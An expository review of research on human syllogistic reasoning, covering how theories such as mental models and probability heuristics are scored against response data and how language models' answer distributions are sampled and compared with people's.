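Researchers only partly understand what makes someone good at the task. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird mention an unpublished correlation of 0.7 between accuracy and working memory, but in a published study they cite, working memory explained only a small part of the variation. In *Investigating the Individual Differences in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Dames and Ragni (2019) found that personality had subtle effects compared with scores on Raven's test of abstract pattern reasoning.

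People also pick up rules during the experiment. Some notice that nothing follows from two negative premises. The rule "two somes, nothing follows" is just as reliable if "some are not" counts as a "some". Each rule covers 16 problems, and four problems fall under both, so a person who knows both rules gets 28 of the 37 invalid problems right without answering "nothing follows" to any valid problem. Riesterer and colleagues also consider a cruder rule, answering "nothing follows" whenever neither premise contains "all". It covers the same 28 problems but gives the wrong answer to the eight valid problems that combine "some" with "no".

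In the pool, "nothing follows" averages 46% on the 16 problems with two "some" premises. Nearly half the participants could know the rule that two such premises have no valid conclusion and always apply it, or everyone could give the answer a little less than half the time. Individual records can distinguish the two. In the first case, many participants will have answered "nothing follows" to all 16 problems or to almost none, and in the second, most will have done so on about seven.

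## Scoring theories of human reasoning against the data

Researchers test a theory of syllogistic reasoning by comparing its predictions with either the pooled answers of a group or the answers of one person at a time. Seven theories that scored between 71% and 84% on pooled answers scored between 18% and 34% on individual answers. Much of that gap comes from differences in how the two tests are scored.

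### Hits and correct rejections

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) needed a measure that could compare very different theories. Only some theories predict how hard each problem is, and theorists disagree about which answers are correct. But for seven theories, the researchers could list the predicted answers to each of the 64 problems, and they checked each list with the theory's proponents.

They then compared the lists with the reliable answers, meaning those that at least 16% of participants gave. A hit is a reliable answer that the theory predicts, and a correct rejection is an unreliable answer that it does not predict. Correct rejections count too because otherwise a theory that predicted all nine answers to every problem would get a perfect score.

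The seven theories are atmosphere, matching, conversion (people reverse premises), mental models, PSYCOP, verbal models, and Chater and Oaksford's probability heuristics model. PSYCOP, by the psychologist Lance Rips, is a program that reasons with formal rules like those of logic. In Thad Polk and Allen Newell's verbal models theory, people use something like mental models in verbal form and never look for counterexamples.

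EA1 ("No A are B, all B are C") shows how the scoring works. In the pooled data its only reliable answer is "No A are C", so a theory can get one hit and eight correct rejections:

| Theory | Answers it predicts for EA1 | Hits | Correct rejections | Total out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere; matching | No A are C; No C are A | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Probability heuristics | No A are C; Some A are not C | 1 | 7 | 8 |
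| Conversion | Nothing follows | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Verbal models | Nothing follows; No C are A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Mental models | Both "no" conclusions; both "some are not" conclusions; nothing follows | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| PSYCOP | Some C are not A; Some A are C; Some C are A | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Mental models theory and PSYCOP get the same score. Only mental models theory predicts the answer that most people gave, but it also predicts four answers that few people gave, which lowers its score to that of PSYCOP.

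### The 2012 results

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird scored the theories on each of the six experiments separately and weighted the results by sample size. The last column below comes from Brand and Ragni, who rescored the same lists on the pooled data, using the Jaccard coefficient to compare the set of predicted answers with the set of reliable ones.

| Theory | Hits | Correct rejections | All correct predictions | Jaccard coefficient |
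|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal models | 63% | 90% | 84% | 0.55 |
| Conversion | 44% | 93% | 83% | 0.43 |
| Mental models | 95% | 74% | 78% | 0.57 |
| Atmosphere | 51% | 85% | 78% | 0.41 |
| PSYCOP | 44% | 85% | 77% | 0.39 |
| Probability heuristics | 52% | 79% | 73% | 0.33 |
| Matching | 59% | 74% | 71% | 0.34 |

The verbal models theory scored highest, but its lead over the conversion theory is well within the margin of error (the 95% confidence intervals are 80% to 89% and 80% to 86%). Its predictions came from the program's default settings, and other settings might have done better. The mental models theory predicted almost every response that people reliably give, but many of its predictions were wrong.

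The comparison left out five theories because their proponents had never published predictions for all 64 problems, because the theories did not cover mistakes, or because they were methods of representing premises more than theories of what people do with them.

Because different people may reason in different ways, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird tested whether merging the predictions of related theories would improve their scores. The two theories based on models scored 76% together and the four based on heuristics scored 66%, in both cases less than the best theory in the group had scored alone. Merging adds correct predictions, but it adds more false ones than correct ones.

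### How much a score of 80% is worth

Suppose that a problem has r reliable answers and that a theory predicts k answers, h of which are hits. It then makes k − h false predictions and misses r − h reliable answers, so its score is

share correct = 1 − (k + r − 2h) / 9.

The average problem has about two reliable answers. Brand and Ragni calculated how random guessing would score on a problem with exactly two. A single guess has a 2/9 chance of being one of them, which gives a score of 8/9, and otherwise it scores 6/9. The average is 71.6%, slightly higher than the score for matching. Making two random guesses lowers the average to 65.4%, even though two is the right number of answers.

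Under the same formula, a theory that predicts no answers scores 7/9, or 78%, because it makes no false predictions and misses two answers. In 2012, atmosphere and mental models only equalled that score, and three other theories fell below it. Percentages in the "all correct predictions" column should therefore always appear with a baseline.

A theory's hit rate and rejection rate both depend heavily on how many answers it predicts, so reporting them separately doesn't solve the problem. Across the models and datasets that Brand and Ragni examined, the rank correlation between the number of predictions and the rejection rate was −0.95. The Jaccard coefficient is harder to inflate by predicting few answers. One random guess scores 0.11 on average, and predicting every answer scores 0.22. I would not call either mental models theory or verbal models theory the winner on this measure, because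 their order depends on the dataset. Mental models theory scores slightly higher on the free responses and leads by a larger margin on the multiple-choice data (0.59 against 0.53), while verbal models theory scores higher on the single-choice data (0.61 against 0.56).

### Two problems with the lists of predictions

The scores also depend on whether the lists represent the theories fairly. Brand and Ragni cite a 2015 objection by Baratgin and colleagues that the list for Chater and Oaksford's probability heuristics model leaves out part of the theory. The model has a rule for when people lose confidence in a conclusion and answer "nothing follows". Under this rule, that answer becomes more likely as the more informative of the two premises becomes less informative. The 2012 list never includes that answer.

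This omission causes many misses, because "nothing follows" is a reliable answer to 46 of the 64 problems in the pool. A crude version of the missing rule would add "nothing follows" whenever neither premise contains "all". That covers 36 problems, and the answer is reliable for 35 of them. On the pooled data, this would raise the model's hits from 53% to about 80% and its total from 73% to 79%, the same total as the atmosphere theory.

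AI2 and IA1 are the same problem with the premises swapped, but the list for conversion has "some" conclusions for AI2 and "nothing follows" for IA1. It has the same asymmetry between AE and EA problems. The proponents checked the lists, so this may be deliberate, but there is no obvious reason why the predictions of a theory about reversing each premise should depend on which premise comes first.

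On the eight IA and EA problems, the printed predictions include two of the 15 reliable answers. Treating these problems like their AI and AE counterparts would raise that to 13. That change alone would add 2.4 points to the theory's total on the pooled data, enough to put it ahead of verbal models. For anyone who reuses the lists, the order of the top two theories depends on such details.

### When a theory has to choose

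Khemlani and Johnson-Laird acknowledge that scoring possible answers rather than probable ones may be unfair to some theories. *On the Matter of Aggregate Models for Syllogistic Reasoning*, by Brand, Riesterer and Ragni, looked only at the most frequent answer to each problem. The mental models and verbal models theories both include that answer in their predictions for more than 80% of problems.

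The researchers then divided the credit by the number of answers a theory predicted. On AA1, for instance, mental models gets one third of a point because "All A are C" is one of its three predictions. Both theories' scores dropped considerably.

For comparison, Brand and colleagues built TransSet, a simple model that gives exactly one answer per problem. It looks for a chain from one end term to the other and passes a set of individuals along it. In AI1 ("All A are B, some B are C"), it takes all the As to B, keeps only some of them on the way to C, and answers "Some A are C". If the first step leaves no individuals to pass on, as in EI1, the model usually answers "nothing follows". When the premises form no chain, as in figures 3 and 4, it tries to make one by reversing a premise with "all" or "no". If it can't, it also answers "nothing follows".

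TransSet matched the most frequent answer on more than 80% of problems without extra guesses. The most frequent answers were already public when its authors wrote its rules, so the result is evidence that a compact rule can reproduce them, but not that it could have predicted them.

### How mReasoner produces a distribution

A fuller theory would predict how many people give each answer. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2021), in *Reasoning About Properties*, present mReasoner, a program that does this by simulation. It solves the same problem many times, with some randomness at each step, and uses the proportion of times it gives each answer as its prediction. Four settings control the randomness.

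The syllogism II1, for example, has the premises "Some architects are bankers" and "Some bankers are chefs". The program first draws a random number of individuals to represent, and the *size* setting determines the average. With an average of three, it may represent two people on one run and four on the next.

It then assigns properties to those people. A typical picture of "Some architects are bankers" has three architects, two of whom are bankers. A fuller picture also allows bankers who are not architects. The *atypicality* setting is the probability that it uses the full range of possibilities instead of only the typical ones.

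Next, the program draws a conclusion from its model. This step has no settings of its own. The conclusion must be true in the model and have the mood that the atmosphere hypothesis predicts. Its direction follows the figural effect in figures 1 and 2, and the program picks the direction at random in the other two. For II1, this gives "Some architects are chefs", the most common human answer.

The *search* setting is the probability that the program looks for a counterexample instead of stopping there. To find one, it can add an individual, move a property from one individual to another, or split one individual into two. Here it splits a person who is an architect, a banker and a chef into an architect who is a banker and another banker who is a chef. No architect is now a chef, so the first conclusion fails.

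The last setting, *reconclude*, is the probability that the program responds to such a failure by trying a weaker conclusion, such as "Some A are not C" in place of "No A are C", and testing that too. Otherwise, it answers "nothing follows". For II1, no weaker conclusion passes the test, so the program gives that answer whatever the setting.

### How well mReasoner fits

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird tried 1,512 combinations of settings. For each one, the program solved all 64 problems 100 times. The combination closest to the 2012 pool had an average size of 3, atypicality of 0.4, search of 0.6 and reconclude of 1. Its shares correlated with the human shares at 0.80, with an RMSE of 0.13.

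mReasoner gets the broad pattern right but is still much further from the pool than another group of people. A table with one ninth in every cell would have an RMSE of 0.17 from the pool, compared with 0.06 for the answers of the 139 people in Ragni2016.

The authors report that the program answers "nothing follows" too often, and comparing the syllogisms II1 and II4 suggests why. With a search setting of 0.6, up to 60% of runs on II1 could end in that answer, compared with 33% of people. The same setting would suit II4, where 61% of people give that answer. But none of the program's four settings changes with the syllogism's figure, so the program has no evident way to match both problems.

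The theory is better at predicting which problems are hard. People's answers are correct 67% of the time when the first conclusion the heuristics produce is valid, compared with 17% when it is not.

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird also repeated their 2012 comparison with mReasoner included, and it beat all seven older theories. But they had tuned mReasoner to the same answers they scored it on, while the older theories' predictions were fixed. They also fitted its settings to each of the 20 Columbia students and got correlations from 0.57 to 0.86, averaging 0.70. For the three groups they sorted these students into, the paper's table gives correlations of 0.78, 0.84 and 0.92, which are the figures to cite, although the text at one point gives correlations above 0.98.

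mReasoner is also useful for comparing other systems, because it simulates whole populations of reasoners. Eisape and colleagues, for example, have placed language models among its simulated reasoners.

### A probabilistic alternative

Zhai, Szymanik and Titov, in *Toward Probabilistic Natural Logic for Syllogistic Reasoning*, predict distributions without mental models. Their simulated reasoner keeps a list of sentences that it takes to be true, starting with the two premises. At each step it either applies a rule of inference, such as turning "No A are B" into "No B are A", or stops and guesses. Every rule has a weight, and the probability of applying rule r in one particular way is

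p(r) = wᵣ / (w_G + Σ cₛwₛ),

where w_G is the weight of guessing, and cₛ is the number of ways in which rule s, with weight wₛ, could apply at that point. If guessing has a weight of 1 and the only available rule has a weight of 3 and one possible use, the reasoner applies the rule three times out of four.

The model's guesses tend to be the conclusion that fits the atmosphere of the premises, but "nothing follows" becomes a more likely guess when the premises carry little information. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes that lead to it.

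Zhai and colleagues estimated the weights from half of the problems in Chater and Oaksford's 1999 table and tested the model on the other half. It classified 153 of 160 answers correctly, or 96%, whereas predicting no answers at all would score about 74%. Its predicted answers were about as widely spread as the human ones. The 96% is not comparable with the 2012 scores, because the 1999 table has only five answers per problem and Zhai and colleagues counted an answer as reliable if at least 30% of participants gave it.

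However, the test was easier than it looks because some problems are logically identical (all four EI problems, for example), so a random split will often put one in the training half and its near-copy in the test half. Keeping logically identical problems together when splitting the data would make the test stricter. The paper reports three versions of the model, with test scores of 83%, 93% and 96%. If the failures of earlier versions guided the later ones, the last score is somewhat too high.

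### Predicting one person at a time

Because the response table does not show who gave which answer, a theory could predict it perfectly and still be wrong about most individuals. This is why Riesterer and colleagues used the program CCOBRA to test predictions on the individual answers in Ragni2016. The procedure imitates an experiment:

1. The program sets aside one of the 139 participants and gives the model the answers of the other 138 to learn from.
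2. It presents a problem that the remaining participant solved, and the model must choose one of the nine answers.
3. It records whether the prediction was right and then reveals what the participant answered.
4. The model may use that answer to adjust its later predictions, and the next problem follows.

The program repeats this for all 64 problems and every participant, 8,896 predictions in all. The score is the percentage that match. In 2019 Riesterer and colleagues obtained these results:

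| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11% |
| Matching | 18% |
| Probability heuristics | 20% |
| Atmosphere | 25% |
| Mental models | 25% |
| PSYCOP | 29% |
| Conversion | 32% |
| Verbal models | 34% |
| Recurrent neural network | 42% |
| Most-frequent answer | 44% |
| Autoencoder (neural network) | 48% |
| Multilayer perceptron (neural network) | 48% |

The mental models theory scored 95% on hits in 2012 but only 25% here, because it can no longer predict several answers at once. The theories' predictions came from the 2012 lists, including their faults, and could not be adjusted using answers from the 138 other people or the person being predicted. Riesterer and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a conservative estimate of how well the theories could do.

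### Why the most-frequent answer is a ceiling

The most-frequent-answer baseline (MFA) predicts, for each problem, the answer that the other 138 people gave most often. It includes no theory of how people reason, yet it scored about ten points or more above every theory.

No model that treats all people alike can be expected to beat it. Such a model must give everyone the same prediction f(x) for problem x, and the share of people for whom that is right is p(f(x) | x). The best choice is always the commonest answer, so the highest possible score is

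ceiling = (1/64) × the sum over all problems of the largest share in the row.

On EA1 in the 2012 pool this share is 71%, and on EO1 ("No A are B, some B are not C") it is 28%. Averaged over all 64 rows, the ceiling is 50% for the pool and 44% for Ragni2016. A model's score therefore means little without the dataset's ceiling, since a score of 45% would be below the pool's ceiling but above Ragni2016's.

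A theory can be valuable without reaching the ceiling, because it derives its predictions from a few principles, whereas the MFA's 64 predictions come straight from the data with no explanation. But Riesterer and colleagues reasonably argue that a theory of the average reasoner should at least predict that reasoner's answers.

To go above the ceiling, a model has to predict different answers for different people. If half of the participants answered "nothing follows" to all 16 problems with two "some" premises, and the other half always drew a "some" conclusion that the model could work out, the MFA would get 50% of these answers right. A model that used each person's first answer to identify their group could get the remaining 15 right, for an average of 97%.

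The two best networks adapt to the participant in this way. The perceptron receives a code for the two moods and the figure, and it trains once more on each answer after it is revealed. The autoencoder learns to fill in gaps in a person's set of 64 answers, so it has more of the participant's answers to work from as the session goes on. The gain over the MFA was only four percentage points, or between two and three more correct predictions per person.

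*Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research* reports a similar result for recommender algorithms. One matched each participant with others who had given similar answers, and another used patterns such as "people who gave this answer to one problem gave that answer to another". Neither was significantly better than the MFA.

### Fitting theories to individuals

Two theories have settings that can differ between people, so fixed lists of predictions understate how well they can match the data. In *Do Models Capture Individuals?*, Riesterer, Brand and Ragni fitted each theory to all of a participant's answers, looking for the settings that reproduced them best. This measures how well a theory can describe someone's answers after the fact, which is much easier than predicting them.

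mReasoner was tested with 14,641 combinations of its four settings. The probability heuristics model has five on–off switches. Four of them control whether the person trusts a conclusion when the more informative premise is "all", "some", "no" or "some are not". A person who doesn't trust the conclusion answers "nothing follows". The fifth switch allows an alternative conclusion, such as "some" in place of "all". Someone who distrusts conclusions from one kind of premise must also distrust those from all the less informative kinds, so the switches allow only about ten different reasoners.

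Individual settings raised the median score by 6 percentage points for mReasoner and 8 for the probability heuristics model, to between 40% and 50%. Only the probability heuristics model scored higher than the most frequent answer (MFA). It did better with ten types of reasoner than mReasoner did with thousands, probably because its switches mainly control how often someone answers "nothing follows", which is where people differ most. In mReasoner, several values of the atypicality setting often fitted the same person equally well, so that setting adds little.

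The two models also fitted many of the same participants poorly. When the researchers ranked participants by how well each model fitted them, the bottom quarters overlapped by 77%. These participants may have answered carelessly or reasoned in ways that neither theory covers.

Brand and Ragni later adapted both models to the multiple-choice data, where the task was to reproduce each person's full selection. Again, only the probability heuristics model did better than predicting the most common response.

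### How much of the rest is noise

If people often answer at random, no model can predict them well, and 48% might be close to the limit. *Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research* examines this with a simulation. The researchers created 256 artificial reasoners, each of which used a different combination of four methods (atmosphere, matching, conversion and correct logic) across the four figures. They then replaced a growing share of the answers with random choices and measured how well the recommender algorithms could still predict the rest.

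Accuracy fell almost linearly as the noise increased. The algorithms' accuracy on the human data corresponded to close to 50% noise. If a share q of answers is random, even a perfect model of the others can be right only 1 − q + q/9 of the time, or 56% when q is one half.

Half of the human data looked random when analyzed with these particular algorithms, but this does not mean that people guess half the time. The researchers suggest that people may instead use many different strategies and switch between them, and that 64 answers from each of 139 people may be too few to tell the strategies apart. They find some support for this, which they call "soft evidence", in the algorithm that works from links between answers. It did better on the human data than on the artificial data, which suggests that real people fall into clusters that the artificial reasoners lacked.

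Riesterer and colleagues took it as another sign of consistency that two of their neural networks learned to reproduce their training data almost perfectly. I find this unconvincing because the autoencoder has more than two million connections and learned from only 138 people, so it could memorise random answers as easily as systematic ones. Memorisation would also explain its much lower score on new people.

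Testing people twice is a more direct way to separate the two explanations. Someone with an unusual but stable strategy will repeat their answers, and someone who is guessing mostly won't. Suppose a person gives answer i to a problem with probability qᵢ, and the two attempts are independent. The probability of the same answer twice is

r = Σ qᵢ².

The best prediction of a person's answer to a syllogism is their most likely answer. If r is the probability that they give the same answer when asked again, this prediction is right with a probability between r and √r. For example, someone who gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time will repeat themselves 58% of the time, and the best prediction is right 70% of the time. The same limits hold for averages over people and problems, so if people repeated 60% of their answers, a model that always predicted each person's most likely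 answer would score between 60% and 77%.

The existing retest data suggest a mixture of stability and change. Bombach and colleagues found stable patterns in the German data, which is evidence against the idea that half of all answers are guesses. But people also change their answers, as at least three of the 20 Columbia students did on EA1 between sittings. Average accuracy doesn't show how often people repeat their answers, because someone can get 32 problems right both times without getting the same 32 right.

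The German data include both sessions for all 100 people, so a researcher can calculate r directly. The result needs careful interpretation because people who remember their earlier answers will repeat them more often than they would in independent attempts, and people who improve with practice will repeat them less often.

### The PRECORE challenge and later models

A public dataset becomes a weaker test each time researchers use it, because they learn which ideas work on those particular people. In *Predicting Individual Human Reasoning*, Ragni, Riesterer and Khemlani (2019) announced the PRECORE challenge, a competition designed to avoid this. The organisers planned to calculate the final scores on unpublished data. Entrants wrote models that ran in CCOBRA, with the usual training data and chance to adapt after each answer. They could use any kind of model, from logical rules to neural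 networks, as long as it gave one precise prediction for each problem.

Combining theories has worked much better for predicting individual answers than it did in the 2012 comparison. Riesterer and colleagues report that an earlier model of theirs, which chose between the predictions of several heuristics, got 43% of individual answers right, while the theories ranged from 18% to 37%. A later composite took operations from the probability heuristics model and verbal models, adapted them to each person, and predicted individuals significantly better than either theory did alone. In 2012 a combination had to predict every answer that any of its member theories predicted, but these models pick one answer, so the alternatives they reject don't count against them.

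The 48% from 2019 is best read as what small networks could learn from 138 people, not as the limit of what is predictable or the best score to date. New scores will be easier to interpret if researchers report them beside the MFA's score for the same participants, and separately for early and late problems. On the first problem, an adaptive model has no data on the person and can't be expected to beat the MFA. If it learns how the person reasons, its lead over the MFA should grow by the 64th problem.

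## Getting comparable answers from a language model

Each row of the human response table comes from many people who each answered the problem once. To get a comparable row from a language model, which is a single system, a researcher has to give it the same problem repeatedly and count the replies. Both methods produce nine percentages, but the spread in the model's row comes from variation in one system's replies rather than differences between people.

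The spread in human answers mixes disagreement between people with inconsistency within each person. Repeated sampling from one model with one prompt can only produce the equivalent of inconsistency. Suppose that people split evenly on II1 between "Some A are C" and "nothing follows". Each person might be sure of their answer and repeat it a week later. If a researcher twice asks a model that gives each answer half the time, its two answers will differ half the time.

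### What temperature does

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how the scores become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose the model answers with a single token and, at a temperature of 1, gives three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Other temperatures change those shares as follows:

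| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.86 bits |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 bits |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 1.50 bits |

Changing the temperature keeps the answers in the same order of probability but lets the researcher choose almost any amount of spread, so matching the human entropy on one problem is weak evidence that the model answers as people do. A better test is to fix one temperature for all 64 problems and see whether the model's answers vary most on the same problems as people's. If the researcher tunes the temperature to human data, the test should use problems that were not used for tuning.

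When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, temperature affects every token of that reasoning. This makes its effect on the final answer harder to predict, and a different temperature can even change which answer is most common.

Pooling answers from many models adds variation between systems, but this can be much smaller than the variation between people. When *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the same survey question, the models' estimates varied far less than human experts' estimates did.

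### A worked example with PaLM 2

Eisape and colleagues tested PaLM 2 models of four sizes against the people in Ragni2016. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They chose 30 sets of three unrelated terms, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, and put each set into all 64 problems. This made 64 × 30 = 1,920 items.
2. The prompt asked for the conclusion that necessarily follows, or "nothing follows" if none does. It listed the nine options in random order, gave the premises and ended by encouraging the model to think step by step.
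3. The model produced 30 replies to each item at a temperature of 0.5, with a limit of 75 tokens per reply. That is 57,600 replies per model.
4. A program searched each reply for the exact wording of one of the options, ignoring capital letters, and discarded replies that contained none.
5. The commonest conclusion among the replies became the model's answer to that item. Each problem therefore had 30 answers, one for each set of terms.

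In the appendix's version of the last step, the researchers take the most common conclusion across all samples and sets of terms, which would leave one answer per problem and no distribution. Their later analyses use distributions, so they probably followed the version in the main text.

Keeping only the most common answer to each item removes much of the variation from sampling. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% on every item, the first will be the most common of 30 replies on about 86% of items, so the response table would show a split of 86 to 14 instead of 60 to 40. Most of the remaining spread comes from the model answering differently when the terms change.

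Exact matching can fail when a reply mentions a conclusion only to reject it, or reaches the 75-token limit before giving an answer. The wording of the options can also affect scores. The prompt printed in the appendix has "some are chemists not artists" instead of "some chemists are not artists". If the models saw that version, it could have lowered their scores on the eight problems for which this is the only valid conclusion, including EA1.

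People had a short training phase and then worked through all 64 problems, while the model received each problem in a separate prompt with no examples. Eisape and colleagues acknowledge that including example problems in the prompt might come closer to the human training phase. People also answered each problem only once, so their lapses are in the data, whereas taking the most common of 30 replies hides the model's lapses.

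### Why the models avoided "nothing follows"

The PaLM 2 models almost never answered "nothing follows", even on the 37 problems where it is correct. Eisape and colleagues therefore limited most of their analyses to the 27 valid problems, which leaves out more than half of the 64 problems in the task.

The researchers tried three other prompts on one of the smaller models. One repeated near the end that sometimes no conclusion is valid. They reported accuracy for these prompts only on the 27 valid problems, so it is unclear whether the reminder worked. Accuracy on those problems was broadly similar with all four prompts.

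They also tried two ways of scoring answers without having the model write anything. In the multiple-choice method, they measured how much the prompt p raised the probability of each conclusion c:

MI(c; p) = log P(c | p) − log P(c | empty prompt).

They then converted these scores into shares. Since exp(MI) is P(c | p) divided by P(c | empty prompt), each conclusion's share is proportional to the factor by which the prompt multiplies its probability. Suppose the prompt raises the probability of "nothing follows" from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and that of "some artists are chemists" from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. The ratios are 10 and 20, so the second conclusion gets twice the share of the first, although it is still 50 times less likely. This correction keeps phrases from getting large shares just because they are short or common, but the resulting distribution differs from the one the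 model would produce if it wrote its own answers.

In the binary method, the researchers showed the model one conclusion at a time and compared its scores for "valid" and "invalid". If none of the eight conclusions had more than a 50% probability of being valid, they recorded "nothing follows". Only this method produced "nothing follows" on a substantial share of problems. Its answers also matched people's most closely, although written reasoning was more accurate on the valid problems.

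The same models can therefore avoid "nothing follows" under one procedure and appear to give it under another, although the binary method never requires them to choose that answer. A model that labeled every conclusion invalid would score 100% on the 37 problems, so researchers must also check its accuracy on the other 27.

Training matters too. The PaLM 2 models in this study had learned to predict text but had no further training to follow instructions. Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, gave the same nine options to models with and without instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests. Their results for Meta's Llama 3 models, with the human averages from the 2012 pool, were:

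| Who answered | Valid problems correct | "Nothing follows" problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 78.2% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 54.4% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, five solved examples of the same problem | 77.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on syllogisms | 94.9% | 97.1% |
| People | 44.6% | 41.0% |

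Instruction tuning helped a lot, but solved examples barely helped. Even when all five examples had the same form as the test syllogism, and so the same correct answer, "nothing follows", the model rarely gave that answer. Training on syllogisms made of invented words almost eliminated the problem.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the untuned 8B model relied on the quantifiers in the premises. The atmosphere hypothesis, which never predicts "nothing follows", accounted for 83% of its mistakes on the invalid problems. The terms in the test problems were related, as in "siameses, cats, felines", so real-world knowledge may also have led the models to draw a conclusion.

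*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating models that have only learned to predict text, questions whether such answers are conclusions at all. It tested models by giving them the sentence "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and one of its two halves. If Ann had lunch, it follows that Sam made dinner, but the reverse inference is invalid. Most models tended to supply the missing half in both cases. The paper attributes this to ordinary text completion, which can produce valid and invalid conclusions equally well. The same mechanism could explain why PaLM 2 nearly always completed a syllogism with a conclusion.

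### What newer models do

PaLM 2 and Llama 3 are old, and their near-total avoidance of "nothing follows" should not be taken as typical. Recent studies mostly have models judge whether a given conclusion is valid, so they do not show how often a current model would choose "nothing follows" from nine options. They do show that strong models can reject conclusions. In the tests by Zang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 rejected nearly every conclusion that is valid only in traditional logic, much as GPT-5 did.

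Unless the prompt specifies that all three kinds of thing in a syllogism exist, a language model that doesn't assume so will seem to overuse "nothing follows", giving it on 42 problems instead of 37.

The choice of terms can also change the logic a model uses. In the study by Zang and colleagues, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the modern verdict on 99% of English items whose subject exists, but the traditional verdict on 98% of those whose subject does not, such as unicorns. The prompt had asked the model to consider whether the terms were empty. Reasoning settings affect the answers too. On English items with existing subjects, the small Qwen3-8B model matched modern logic 70% of the time in its ordinary mode and 98% in its "thinking" mode.

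With most current models, the more likely problem is that their answers vary too little. If a model solves a syllogism correctly nearly every time, more samples will not reveal the mistakes people make. Some procedures also discard the variation that does exist. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* sampled up to ten verdicts at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, stopped early if the first five agreed, and kept the majority verdict. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but a model that says "valid" 80% of the time will give five identical verdicts about a third of the time, and the procedure will then record it as completely certain.

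*Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret "why" questions, kept the whole distribution of answers. The researchers took 50 samples per item from GPT-5.2 and three other models, then added 0.5 to the count of every option so that none had a probability of zero. With nine options, an answer that never appears would get 0.5 / (50 + 4.5), or about 0.9%. This design would suit syllogisms, especially if each one were tested with several sets of terms. Researchers could then separate random variation from sensitivity to wording by comparing how often two replies agree when the terms are the same and when they differ.

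A model's explanation can be faulty even when its answer is correct. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) asked GPT-5 whether each of 256 syllogisms was satisfiable, meaning that its statements could all be true together, and had it draw a diagram where possible. With ordinary words as terms, the model judged 255 correctly but gave a faulty explanation for 16 of them. Researchers should therefore ask for the final answer in a separate field and score only that.

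### Giving a model different personalities

A researcher can vary the prompt to imitate disagreement between people. In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) wrote ten personality descriptions, one for the high end and one for the low end of each "Big Five" trait, such as extraversion. They asked several models to answer as people with those personalities.

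The human data covered 45 items, only eight of them syllogisms. Participants rated each conclusion on a six-point scale from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true". Each item had 30 quick answers and 30 slower ones from the same people. They gave the quick answers under time pressure, after solving a riddle.

For the baseline, the researchers sampled each model ten times at a temperature of 1 without a personality. For the main test, they took ten samples for each personality and kept the most common answer. They then used a genetic algorithm to search for the best weight for each personality. The algorithm began with 256 sets of weights, combined the better ones to make new sets, and repeated this for eight generations. The researchers tested the weights on items the algorithm had not used.

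On the six-point scale, personality prompts matched the human distributions as well as the baseline or better. The fitted weights were only slightly better than equal ones, and the advantage did not hold when the researchers reduced the scale to three options. The models were poor at predicting how much people's answers varied. Part of the benefit may come from extra sampling, since the personality method used 100 replies per item and the baseline ten.

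Weights also have a built-in limit. If personality k gives answer y to problem x with probability pₖ(y | x), and its weight is wₖ, the combined share is

p(y | x) = Σ wₖ pₖ(y | x), where the weights add up to 1.

The weighted share of an answer cannot exceed the highest share that any single personality gives it. If all ten personalities solve EA1 correctly, no set of weights can reproduce the usual human mistake.

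Personality may also be the wrong thing to vary for syllogisms, since Dames and Ragni found that it had only subtle effects on people's answers. Prompts based on known differences between people, such as how readily they answer "nothing follows", would be a more promising test.

### Training on human answers

Researchers can also train a model on real answers instead of describing imaginary people to it. The best-known example is Centaur (2024), an existing language model trained further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the behaviour of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did.

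This kind of training makes the choice of temperature less arbitrary. Suppose people give answer i with probability hᵢ and the model predicts it with probability pᵢ. Training minimises the average loss, −Σ hᵢ log pᵢ, which is lowest when pᵢ = hᵢ for every answer. A temperature of 1 is the natural setting because training pushes the model's probabilities at that temperature towards the human shares. How close they come depends on the model and the data.

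A bigger model is not always necessary. Centaur uses a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that extra size improves performance on tasks outside Psych-101 without improving the fit to Psych-101. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that any assessment of such a model must examine its training data carefully. For syllogisms, that means checking whether the training data include the human answers used for the test.

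*Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model to predict what someone will do in one experiment from what they did in another. Brand and Ragni's 95-person dataset, which covers several kinds of reasoning, would suit a similar test.

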